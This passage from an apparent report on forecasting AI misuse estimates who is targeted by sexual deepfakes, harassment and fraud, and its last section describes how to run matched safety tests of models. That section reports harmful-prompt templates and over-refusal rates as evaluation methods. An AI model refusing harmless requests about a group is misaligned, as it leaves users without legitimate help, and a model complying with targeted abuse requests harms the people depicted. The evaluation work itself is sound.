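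UNICEF's statement does not give separate figures for girls and boys. The national reports that the partners are publishing during 2026 may give this breakdown. They include ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Mexico* (2026) and *Disrupting Harm in Serbia* (2026). However, a single country's sample may be too small to show whether the rates for girls and boys differ. With 1,000 children and a rate of 4%, the 95% confidence interval under simple random sampling is about 2.8% to 5.2%. Household surveys usually interview people in clusters of neighbouring homes, which widens the interval.

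Suppose one country's sample contained 500 girls and 500 boys, and 25 of the girls and 15 of the boys reported a deepfake. The rates would be 5% and 3%, a ratio of about 1.7, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from 0.9 to 3.1, so the survey could not rule out equal risk. If all 11 countries produced the same numbers, the interval for the pooled ratio would be roughly 1.4 to 2.0, enough to show that girls were at greater risk. A pooled breakdown by sex would therefore be more useful to a forecaster than a breakdown for any single country.

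Estimates for smaller groups are much less reliable. If the true rate among children with a disability were 4%, a sample of 50 would include two cases on average. It would have a 13% chance of including none, which would make the group look safe, and a 14% chance of including four or more, which would make the rate look at least twice as high as it is. To estimate a 4% rate to within two percentage points, a survey needs about 370 people from the group. Researchers studying a small group therefore have to recruit extra members of it and then give their answers less weight in the national total.

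In September, UNICEF Innocenti published a larger study, *Through Children's Eyes*, which covers 21 countries and estimates that 20 million children aged 12 to 17 experienced sexual exploitation or abuse through digital technology in a single year. According to UNICEF's press release for the study, *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026), someone had shared sexual images of 4 million of them without their consent. These totals are of little use for estimating how often people make fakes, because they are not specific to AI and the interviews in 12 of the countries took place mainly in 2020 and 2021, before today's image generators existed.

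The study is more useful on whether children tell anyone afterwards. In more than 40% of cases the child had told nobody, and fewer than 1% of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. IPS News, reporting on the study, describes communities that blame or shame girls and play down what boys say happened to them. Girls and boys may therefore differ in how often they stay silent as well as why, so comparing their complaints would be a poor guide to who is at risk.

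### Who appears in the material and the requests

Content counts do not depend on victims coming forward. Several recent ones cover sites where people share tools for making images. A user can train a small add-on for a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion, on photographs of one person. Anyone who downloads the add-on can then make new pictures of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 such add-ons, 96% of which targeted women. Few had openly sexual labels, but the researchers suspect that some creators disguise the purpose of their add-ons to comply with the sites' rules. The 96% figure therefore describes tools that people could use to make sexual images, though some users will have made harmless ones.

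*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) covers 33,804 such add-ons from Civitai, one of the largest sharing sites. The researchers gave the file names and promotional tags to three language models to find out whom the add-ons depicted, and kept only the entries for which all three agreed on the person's gender. Language models have much more information about celebrities than about private people, so this method will work well for a singer but badly for a student like Maya.

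Civitai also had a marketplace where users offered rewards for content. These requests are close to what the burden formula calls attempts, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) sorts them by target. Of 323 requests for deepfakes, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, and 23 of those targeted women. With so few sexual requests, the true share targeting women could be from about 79% to nearly 100%.

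The imbalance toward women is specific to sexual deepfakes. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023), which looked at deepfake videos of all kinds, counted 1,528 male victims and 445 female ones. A 2019 industry study, as reported in *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture* (2022), found only women in sexual deepfakes but mostly men in the non-sexual ones on YouTube, which often showed politicians and business figures. A forecaster who applied the sex ratio from a general collection of deepfakes to intimate images would get the wrong answer, and one who applied the ratio from intimate images to fraud could make the same mistake.

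The tools available have also affected whom people target. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind this abuse, describes an early app called DeepNude that could not produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. General-purpose models have no such limit, so the share of requests that target men could rise even if users' preferences stayed the same.

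Counts from a single site go out of date quickly. MrDeepFakes, which was both a library of sexual deepfakes and a forum for people who made them, shut down a week after it became clear that the United States would pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes this abuse a federal crime. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared activity in the sexual deepfake sections of three other forums with activity in sections for other pornography, which they used to estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure. Their results suggest that the two events may have changed where and when people made and shared deepfakes without reducing the amount, so a falling count on one site may only mean that its users have left.

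### Why the surveys and the counts disagree

There were about nine women for every man in the Civitai requests, and 24 AI models of women for every one of a man in *Deepfakes on Demand*. Among the surveyed adults who reported an altered image, there were 0.7 women for every man. We can roughly estimate how much of this gap each of the usual explanations could account for.

Many victims do not know what has happened, because someone who makes a picture for private pleasure, or to show off in a closed group, has no reason to tell the person in it. Umbach and colleagues think that women may be less likely than men to find out, partly because men share images of women among themselves. Even a modest difference in awareness could explain why more men than women reported altered images. If female victims were 70% as likely as male victims to find out, the true rates would be equal. But a difference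 in awareness could not bring the rates for altered images close to the ratios in the content counts. Since 9.4% of men reported an altered image, nine female victims for every male victim would mean that 85% of all women were victims, and a ratio of 24 would mean more than 200%. Deepfake video is a narrower measure, reported by 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women. For video, a ratio of nine is possible only if about 19 out of 20 female victims were unaware.

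The targets' fame explains more of the difference between the surveys and the counts. In the 2019 count, 99% of the women in sexual deepfakes were entertainers, and Umbach and colleagues point out that such people are unlikely to fill in online surveys. There are also too few of them to affect a national rate. Even if each of the 35,000 models depicted a different American woman, those women would make up less than 0.03% of adult women in the United States. The surveys and the counts could both be accurate because they describe almost entirely different people.

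Among members of the US Congress, who have the same job and broadly similar public exposure, women were at far greater risk than men, so fame does not explain the difference. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation in which the American Sunlight Project, a civil society group, searched eleven deepfake sites for members of Congress and found 26, of whom 25 were women. Women held a little over a quarter of the seats, so about seven of the 26 would have been women if the people making the images had ignored sex.

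One heavily targeted person can dominate a count of images or models, because such counts tally content instead of people. The same investigation found tens of thousands of items depicting those 26 politicians, or many hundreds each on average. But nearly all of the 26 were women, so counting the same people repeatedly doesn't explain the gender imbalance.

Broad wording does not explain well why men reported altered images more often than women. If the gap existed only because the question covered trivial edits, a stricter question should have narrowed it. Instead the gap widened, from men being 1.4 times as likely as women to report altered images to 2.2 times as likely to report deepfake videos. Part of that increase may reflect knowledge rather than experience, since men were nearly twice as likely to say they were quite familiar with deepfake pornography, and a woman who had never heard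 of it might not have recognised a video as a deepfake.

Some of the men were describing jokes. An Australian man in his fifties or early sixties attributed his experience to "army boys" having a laugh, and male victims were more likely than female ones to say they found the experience funny or flattering. Umbach and colleagues deliberately worded the questions neutrally to include incidents that respondents did not regard as abuse. The paper does not report how many of the altered images were jokes. If jokes made up a third of the men's reports and none of the women's, the rates without them would be 6.3% for men and 6.6% for women. Jokes could therefore explain why men reported a higher rate, but, like unawareness, they do not explain the large ratios in the counts.

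Differences in motive probably matter more. An extortionist has to contact the victim, and may never post the image if the victim pays, so extortion will show up in surveys but seldom in content counts. Men were 1.9 times as likely as women to report that someone had threatened them with deepfake pornography. Images that people make for their own gratification or to share with other fans show up in content counts because they appear on public sites, but surveys often miss them because the person depicted often never hears of them. Each method therefore picks up more of one type of offence, and the two types seem to have different victims.

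Some respondents may simply have answered carelessly. Deepfake video is rare enough that a few careless answers can distort the result. If one man in 100 had ticked "yes" to every question without reading, that would account for most of the 1.6%. YouGov reduced this problem by screening out bots and people who answered too fast, but such checks are imperfect.

A forecaster should make separate estimates for different kinds of targeting rather than average the surveys with the counts, because the two overlap so little. For public figures, the evidence supports an estimate of about nine or more women targeted for every man. For private adults targeted by partners, acquaintances or extortionists, it supports roughly equal numbers of women and men among those who know they are victims, but the number of unaware victims is unknown. For schoolchildren, reports from schools suggest that the victims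 are mostly girls, but estimating the sex ratio requires the UNICEF breakdown.

The weight to give each kind of targeting depends on the product. A downloadable model that users can train on a celebrity's photographs will attract different requests than an image editor on a phone or a chatbot that answers in public on a social network, as Grok did on X in late 2025. The overall level of targeting is uncertain for every product, because the adult survey dates from mid-2023 and Umbach and colleagues expected the rates to rise as the tools became easier to use.

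A new survey could resolve much of the disagreement by asking anyone who reports a fake image whether it was a still or a video, who made it, how they found out, whether it came with a threat and whether they minded. Researchers could also ask people who make the images whom they depicted. In the 2023 survey, 1.0% of adults admitted to creating deepfake pornography, nearly as many as the 1.2% who said that someone had created it of them. Since one person can target many others, and some creators presumably didn't admit it, there may be a large number of victims who are either famous or unaware of the images. Creators' answers would be one of the few ways to count the unaware victims.

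### Adjusting for severity

Image abuse did women more harm than men, even though they reported it equally often. Among respondents who had suffered any of the five kinds of abuse, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to say that their most significant experience had damaged their mental health, with a 95% interval of 1.40 to 2.04. Multiplying the ratio of the two victimisation rates by this figure gives a simple comparison of burdens:

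(22.3 ÷ 22.7) × 1.69 ≈ 1.66

On this measure, women's burden from image abuse is about 1.66 times men's. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1.35 to 2.05, assuming the errors in the two ratios are independent.

The result is the share of all women who say that image abuse has damaged their mental health, divided by the share of all men who say so. That interpretation needs no severity weights, but calling the result a ratio of burdens requires further assumptions. Every case of damage to mental health must count as equally bad, and other kinds of harm must count for nothing. Each victim's most significant experience must represent all of that person's experiences, so someone abused for years counts the same as someone abused once. Women and men must also be equally likely to know about the abuse and equally willing to admit that it hurt them. If men are more reluctant to admit it,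 the ratio of 1.66 is too high.

The choice of harm changes the ratio moderately. Women were 2.0 times as likely as men to say that the perpetrator had also abused them in other ways, and 1.55 times as likely to report damage to an intimate relationship. Using these figures instead would give ratios of about 1.96 and 1.52.

What counts as victimisation makes a larger difference. The next table applies the same figure of 1.69 to three measures from the survey. Umbach and colleagues calculated that figure for image abuse in general, so the second and third rows also assume that fake images affect women and men in the same proportions as real ones.

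| What counts as victimisation | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's | Multiplied by 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any image abuse | 22.3% | 22.7% | 0.98 | 1.66 |
| Digitally altered sexual image | 6.6% | 9.4% | 0.70 | 1.19 |
| Deepfake pornographic video | 0.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Women bear more of the burden than men in the first row and less in the last. The middle row is closest to the misuse at issue, and its ratio is between about 0.9 and 1.5 after allowing for sampling error, so the burden could be equal. Starting from the Civitai requests, with nine women for every man, the same adjustment would give a ratio of about 15. The choice of data source therefore changes the ratio about twentyfold, while the severity adjustment changes it by a factor of 1.69. Extra effort is better spent finding out who the victims are than refining the weights.

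The weights still need to come from victims. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2026) tested how onlookers judge the harm by showing 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia computer-generated nude images of Black, East Asian and white women and men, who were presented as victims of deepfake abuse. Participants thought the women suffered more than the men, which agrees with what victims report. But American participants thought the creation of such an image did less harm to the Black woman than to the white or East Asian woman. A forecaster who took severity weights from the American public would lower the forecast burden for Black women because of other people's prejudice, without any evidence that they suffer less.

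## Estimate who will be targeted by harassment and fraud

A forecaster who used one list of vulnerable groups for every kind of misuse would get some of them wrong, because a group at high risk from one kind may be at low risk from another. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) reports figures for 2025 from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). People aged 60 and over were more than four times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a fake technical support service, but 14% less likely to report losing money to fraud overall. People in their twenties complained about sextortion, which means threatening to publish someone's sexual images, more than any other age group, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

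### Harassment of women in public roles

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of people who work in human rights, activism and journalism. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of 641 women from 119 countries, who responded between August and November 2025. The survey asked whether, as far as they knew, any of the online abuse they had experienced had involved AI. Of the 558 women who answered this question, 23.8% (about 133) said yes.

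The question had no time limit, so the answers can't give the yearly rate that the burden formula needs. The answers also depend on whether each woman could tell that AI was involved. Someone who finds a fake video of herself will probably suspect AI, but someone who receives 200 threatening messages can't know whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. The 133 women are 21% of the full sample of 641, but would be 30% of the about 448 who said they had experienced online violence in the course of their work, if all 133 were in that group.

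Fake images seem to be a minority of the AI-assisted abuse. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the same survey, found that 6% of the women had been the target of deepfakes or other manipulated images. Even if all of them answered yes to the AI question, roughly three-quarters of the women who reported AI-assisted abuse must have experienced some other kind. A developer whose model produces only text therefore can't assume that harassment is a problem only for companies that make image generators.

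Thirty percent of writers and other public communicators, including influencers, reported AI-assisted abuse, compared with 28% of human rights defenders and activists and 19% of journalists and media workers. These groups overlap because respondents could choose more than one occupation.

### Why this survey cannot give a rate ratio

Posetti and colleagues sent the survey through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and groups that work on gender equality or journalists' safety. They relied partly on "snowballing", in which respondents pass the survey on to people they know, and also invited participants in a similar 2020 survey who had agreed to help with future research. The sample was therefore not random, and the researchers say the results are not generalisable.

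People who have suffered abuse may be more willing than others to answer a survey about it. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 women in these professions, 100 of whom have suffered AI-assisted abuse. If 30% of the victims and 10% of the other women answer, the researchers will receive 30 answers from victims and 90 from the others. They will estimate a rate of 25%, when the true rate is 10%.

A rate ratio also needs a comparison group. The survey had answers from 210 men, but the two reports cover only the women. Adding the men would not solve the problem, because selection could affect them differently. If men faced the same 10% risk as women, but male victims were no more likely to respond than other men, the survey would put the men's rate at 10% and show a ratio of 2.5 between two groups at equal risk.

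Changes in who chooses to answer a survey can also distort trends. In 2020, 20% of the women journalists surveyed linked an offline attack or harassment to online abuse, and by 2025 the share was 42%. Posetti and colleagues found the increase statistically significant, but their test assumes random samples, so it can't rule out a change in who chose to answer. The share who had experienced any online violence barely changed, from 73% to 75%.

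The survey establishes that people already use AI to abuse women in these professions, in more ways than making fake images. This justifies giving activists, journalists and influencers their own entries in a forecast, though the survey doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate the numbers for those entries.

To estimate risk by religion, ethnicity, sexuality and disability, a forecaster needs a survey that draws people at random from the general population, includes men, recruits extra members of small groups and asks about the past year. Posetti and colleagues plan to publish results by race, religion and sexual orientation, but these will come from the same self-selected sample. The ten-country survey of image abuse is closer to what is needed. It found a much higher rate among LGBTQ+ adults, which is a reason to look for large gaps in harassment too, but it did not cover threats or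 insults in general. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cites a study in which race and gender were among the strongest predictors of how severe cyberbullying was. That finding could inform a severity weight, but it does not show which groups are bullied more often.

### Fraud: the number of victims and the money lost

The FTC's complaint figures are much larger and allow comparison between age groups for each type of fraud. The next table shows how likely people aged 60 and over were to report a loss in 2025 relative to adults aged 18 to 59, adjusted for the size of each group.

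| Type of fraud | Relative likelihood of reporting a loss |
|---|---|
| Technical support | 4.2 |
| Prizes and sweepstakes | 2.1 |
| Romance | 1.5 |
| All fraud | 0.86 |

The overall figure is below 1 because younger adults report more losses to other common types of fraud. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), which covers complaints from 2024, lists online shopping fraud, fake investments and fake jobs among these types.

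Older people are worse off when harm is measured in money. According to Almazora, they reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, with a median loss of about $900 for those aged 60 and over and $2,000 for those aged 80 and over. The 6% of their loss reports that involved more than $100,000 accounted for 70% of the money lost. Older people lost more to fake investments, $1.06 billion, than to any other type of fraud, even though in 2024 they were much less likely than younger adults to report losing money to one.

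The FBI's figures for 2025 show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Age | All complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint | Sextortion complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 | 11,316 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 | 22,061 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 | 11,855 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 | 7,791 |
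| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 | 5,139 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 | 6,121 |

People aged 60 and over made the most complaints, but their age band is far wider than the others. It includes nearly twice as many Americans as the 40–49 band, so people in their forties made roughly 1.6 times as many complaints per person as those aged 60 and over.

People under 30 made about half of the sextortion complaints that gave an age, while those aged 60 and over made fewer than a tenth but lost a third of the money. Victims under 20 lost an average of about $115. A forecaster who measured severity in dollars would conclude that sextortion barely affects teenagers, and would miss the non-financial harm the FBI describes, in which offenders threaten to publish a child's pictures unless the child sends more.

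### Who complains

Complaints depend on people's willingness to report as well as on what happened to them. About 74% of older people's fraud reports to the FTC in 2024 involved no loss, and older people filed such reports at a much higher rate than younger adults. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at spotting fraud before they pay, more inclined to report an attempt that failed, or both. Being better at spotting fraud would mean that fraudsters approach them often but succeed less, while being more inclined to report would mean that the number of complaints overstates how often fraudsters approach them.

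The design of the complaint form also affects the age pattern. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) notes that giving an age is optional and that only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included one. When the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, two economists found that complaints rose and that the share from older people rose the most. Comparing the figures from before and after the change could therefore give the false impression that fraudsters had started targeting older people more. For people aged 80 and over, someone else, such as a relative or carer, filed about 16% of the 2024 reports, so old people who live alone may be less likely to appear in the figures.

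The FTC has tried to estimate how much fraud goes unreported. One study compared customer records from nine FTC court cases with the agency's complaints database to see how many of the people affected had complained. On average, 2.0% complained in cases with an average loss under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. Applying those rates to the losses reported for 2024 gives estimated total losses of $195.9 billion for all ages and $81.5 billion for older people. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size made up 93% of the reported dollars. If everyone who lost at least $10,000 complained, the estimates fall to $31.3 billion and $10.1 billion. For 2025, the FTC's range for older people is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion.

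The assumption changes the distribution of harm as well as the total. Adults aged 60 or over suffer 42% of the losses in the high estimate for 2024 and 32% in the low one. They make up about three in ten American adults, so their loss per head is around 1.7 times that of younger adults in the high estimate and 1.1 times in the low one. Both estimates also assume that old and young victims of similar losses are equally likely to complain. If older victims were twice as likely to complain, the true ratio of older to younger people losing money would be 0.43 instead of 0.86, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 1.7. We therefore cannot tell from complaints alone which age group fraudsters harm more often.

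Surveys avoid this problem because the researcher approaches the respondent. *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), a survey by AARP, the American association for older people, found that 38% of adults, and 41% of those aged 50 and over, had ever lost money to fraud or had sensitive information stolen and misused. That implies around 35% for those under 50. The gap is small, and older people have had more years in which to be defrauded, so the yearly risk could easily be higher among the young.

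A forecaster also can't add the two agencies' figures together. The FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FTC left those complaints out of its 2024 figures by age because the FBI records age in different bands. All of these figures are American. A country with different banks, telephone networks and pensions may have a different pattern, so a forecast for a worldwide release needs local data.

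### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025. It uses the label "AI related" to describe the tool involved, and applies it only to complaints that already have a crime type. In the first year, the label covered 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. One year of data is not enough to show a trend.

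Fake investments accounted for $632 million of those losses. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a fraudster clones the voice of a loved one who is supposedly in trouble. Victims of these scams usually find out soon afterwards that their relative was safe, so they are more likely than most victims to realise that the voice was fake. Victims' failure to recognise AI therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

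Elsewhere, it could matter a great deal that victims don't know AI was used. The FBI notes that all investment fraud cost more than $8 billion, compared with $632 million for cases labelled as involving AI, and takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. This is plausible, since a victim who spends weeks exchanging messages with a stranger cannot see how the stranger writes them. But the gap could be just as large if most fraudsters had not used AI. If victims are right when they say AI was involved, the label gives a minimum for the number of AI-assisted cases, but it gives no maximum.

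### When old patterns carry over

Because direct evidence on AI-assisted abuse is scarce, most forecasts will have to start from older forms of abuse. Old patterns are most likely to persist when the motive determines the target. Someone who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend or silence a journalist will target that person whatever tool they use. AI may make such attacks more frequent or more damaging without changing who is targeted. Likewise, fraudsters after large sums will look for people with savings, with or without AI.

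The FBI's tables allow a rough test of this for fraud. For each type of crime, one can multiply the share of all losses that fell on people aged 60 and over by the AI-related losses of that type. Adding up the results and dividing by total AI-related losses gives the share that older people would bear if AI had not changed who loses money to each crime. The same calculation works for the number of complaints.

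| Share from people aged 60 and over | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 20% | 37% |
| AI-related, predicted from the crime types | 20% | 39% |
| AI-related, actual | 14% | 39% |

The old pattern of financial losses predicts the new one almost exactly. But investment fraud makes up nearly four-fifths of the losses in the calculation, so the match is good evidence for investment fraud and weak evidence for any other crime.

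The prediction does not hold for complaints. Older people may be less likely to notice or mention that a fraudster used AI. Fraudsters with AI may also be reaching younger people they would previously have ignored. In addition, the breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, and the rest may come from younger people. A survey that asked victims of all ages the same detailed questions about how the fraudster communicated could help distinguish between these explanations.

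Even when the motive stays the same, a forecaster has to choose the past pattern of harm that fits the product. In 2024, people aged 80 and over reported far more losses to frauds that began with a phone call than to frauds that began any other way, while older people as a whole reported the most losses to frauds that began on social media. The developer of a voice model should therefore pay particular attention to people aged 80 and over. For a model that writes messages or makes profile pictures, a better starting point is fraud on social media, where older people lose the most money to fake investments and romances.

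Old patterns can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to any one model. Older people's reported losses to job scams rose by nearly 300% between 2023 and 2024, partly because of a new scheme in which victims do simple online tasks and then have to pay to withdraw their supposed earnings. Phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect changes in how people or officials classify complaints, but a forecast based on the 2023 figures would have been badly wrong either way.

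### When lower costs bring new targets

Old patterns are less reliable when people were safe because attacks were too expensive or difficult, rather than because attackers lacked a motive. Suppose a fraudster pays someone $20 to carry on each conversation, and one conversation in 100 leads to a payment. The fraudster profits only from people who would pay more than $2,000. If a chatbot cuts the cost of a conversation to 50 cents, anyone who would pay more than $50 is worth approaching. People with modest savings, who look fairly safe in the old figures, could see the largest proportional rise in attempts.

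There is some evidence that labour limits fraud of this kind. The FBI reports that the organised groups behind most cryptocurrency investment scams use human trafficking victims as forced labour, and that fraudsters already use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. The complaints do not yet clearly show a shift towards poorer victims. Younger people are overrepresented in AI-related complaints, which would fit such a shift, but would also fit older people failing to notice AI.

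Private individuals are the best-documented new targets, and the evidence comes from fake intimate images. Almost everyone in the 2019 count of sexual deepfakes was an entertainer, while UNICEF's recent estimate covers ordinary children. The 2019 count looked at public websites, so it would have missed most private victims, but fakes of children were probably much rarer when each one took time and technical skill to make. Celebrities are still targeted, so easier tools seem to have added new victims without displacing the old ones.

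Language may have protected some people from fraud in the same way. Fraudsters choose victims by language when they can. In 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were posing as American health insurers and Chinese police to target Chinese speakers in the United States. The summary of that warning in the FBI's annual report does not mention AI, and a gang whose members speak Chinese would not need it. Few gangs have members who write Icelandic or Latvian, so a low rate of fraud among speakers of a small language may reflect a shortage of fluent fraudsters rather than the speakers' caution. A model that writes the language well would remove that protection, particularly if its safeguards are weaker in that language.

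A forecaster could deal with this by giving a range. In an invented example, 0.2% of the speakers of a small language lose money to message-based fraud each year, compared with 1% of people of similar age and income who speak a major language. If the old pattern holds, the forecast is 0.2%. If language was the only barrier and the model removes it completely, the forecast is 1%. Because the two forecasts differ fivefold, it matters a lot why the old rate was low. The forecaster could ask local banks and police whether the fraud attempts they see are rare or just badly written.

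### What incident databases add

A database of reported AI incidents can reveal a new kind of target sooner than surveys or annual complaint figures. One well-documented case is enough to justify including a group in the forecast. A good report also includes details that a complaint form may miss, such as how the offender found the victim, which tool they used and what they wanted.

Databases are a poor guide to how common each kind of case is, because the bias towards newsworthy cases that Hoffmann describes applies to victims as well as technologies. Suppose offenders target 1,000 private individuals and 10 celebrities. If journalists report one in 1,000 of the private cases and half of the celebrity cases, the database will contain one private individual and five celebrities.

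News coverage can distort comparisons between crimes too. Victims told the FBI they had lost more than 100 times as much to AI-related investment fraud as to distress scams, but a scam that clones a relative's voice makes a better news story than a long exchange of messages about cryptocurrency. Coverage is also unlikely to include victims who tell nobody, and only a quarter of the women in the UN Women survey had reported online violence to the police.

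Anyone using a database to estimate who will be targeted should count victims rather than articles and record how each case came to light. If most entries about a group come from court records one year and a newspaper's investigation the next, a rise in entries may reflect the investigation rather than more abuse. Searching the local press in each country where the developer plans to release the model would also help find victims whom the English-language media overlook.

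## Test whether the system protects each group equally

Users determine how many attempts each group faces, but the compliance rate depends on the developer's safeguards, which may protect some groups better than others. A matched test measures that difference. Testers write a harmful request, make copies that differ only in the target's group, and compare how often the model complies with each version. Economists study hiring the same way, by sending employers CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name.

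Bias researchers already use this design to study how models treat their users. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identified 706 harmless prompts that models completed for some stated user identities and refused for others. A misuse test instead varies the target while keeping the user the same.

### How to build a matched test

Testers start with base requests that make sense for any target. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) took harmful prompts from a public collection, kept those that a user could aim at anyone, and replaced the target with a blank. Filling 800 of these templates with 41 groups produced 32,800 prompts, most of them asking for hostile or stereotyped writing. Generic requests leave out attacks that work on only one group, so testers have to measure compliance with requests for those attacks separately. For example,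 a threat to tell a man's family that he is gay has no equivalent for a heterosexual man.

Next, testers choose how to signal the target's identity. Khorramrouz and Levy named the group outright, and found that writing "Jewish people" instead of "Jews" made no significant difference. But an explicit label can make a model more cautious. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) studied the tendency to treat Black girls as older and more culpable than their white peers. When prompts stated the girls' race and asked for ratings, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated Black girls lower than white girls on traits such as defiance. When only first names suggested race, and the model had to assign suspensions and detentions to misbehaving pupils, it suspended Black girls 16 percentage points more often than white girls. Real users seldom label their targets, so a test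 should include names, photographs or biographical details as well as labels. Names also suggest age and social class, so the test should use many names for each group.

Testers then send each version of each request in a new conversation, in random order and with the same settings. They need to repeat the requests the same number of times for each group, because *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates in four models drifted as researchers repeated identical prompts.

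Replies are hard to score. Khorramrouz and Levy sorted them into refusals, compliance and partial refusals, which do the task but add a disclaimer or an ethical warning. They used keywords to identify most of the refusals and language models to classify the remaining replies. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human labels, the automatic labels scored 98.4 for refusals but only 53.5 for compliance and 55.9 for partial refusals. For a forecast, a hateful essay with a disclaimer should count as compliance, because the disclaimer doesn't make it less usable.

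Scoring errors matter most when they differ between groups. Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests about each of two groups, but the scorer recognises 90% of the harmful replies about one group and 60% of those about the other. The measured rates will be 9% and 6%, even though the true rates are equal. Testers can reduce this error by hiding the group's name from the scorer where possible, and by having people check a random sample of replies about each group. The checkers should include people who know the group, because only they will recognise some insults.

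### Why the test needs harmless requests too

A model that refuses everything about a group will appear to protect it. Testers therefore need to pair each harmful request with a harmless one about the same group and a similar subject. For example, they could pair a request for a threatening letter to a Muslim councillor with a request for a polite letter to the same councillor about parking.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models. The table gives four of its results on one set of test prompts.

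| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still fulfilled more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated, so neither can be used to estimate the other.

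Image generators can have the same fault. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0% of prompts about race and 29.9% of those about religion. The refused prompts included neutral ones, such as one about the social environment for women in Bangladesh. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3% of prompts. A tester who sent only harmful prompts might have credited Nano Banana 2 with protecting ethnic minorities, when it was partly just refusing prompts on the topic.

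### How many prompts a test needs

For two independent sets of prompts, the standard approximation of the number needed per group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 prompts per group, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. In Anthropic's child safety tests, Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 0.1% on single prompts. Telling that rate from 0.2% would take about 23,500 prompts per group.

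Pairing reduces these numbers. Some requests are harder than others for a model to recognise as harmful, whoever the target is, and comparing two versions of the same request removes much of that variation. Suppose testers send 1,000 pairs, and the model complies with both versions 38 times, with only group A's version 12 times and with only group B's version 62 times. The compliance rates are 5% for group A and 10% for group B, and the evidence of unequal treatment is the imbalance between 12 and 62.

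For paired yes-or-no results, the formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, subtracts 2*ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) from the square brackets above, where *ρ* is the correlation between the paired answers. In the example *ρ* is about 0.5, so 226 pairs would be enough to tell 5% from 10%, and about 1,200 would be needed to tell 1% from 2%. When Kotawala compared pairs of models on the same questions, pairing cut the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction could differ when testers compare groups of targets, so they should estimate the correlation in a small pilot.

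Paraphrased prompts make a test look larger than it is. If testers write ten paraphrases of each of 43 requests, they have 430 prompts. But if the answers to paraphrases of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the set gives only as much information as about 78 independent prompts (430 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, as if the test had a ninth as many questions.

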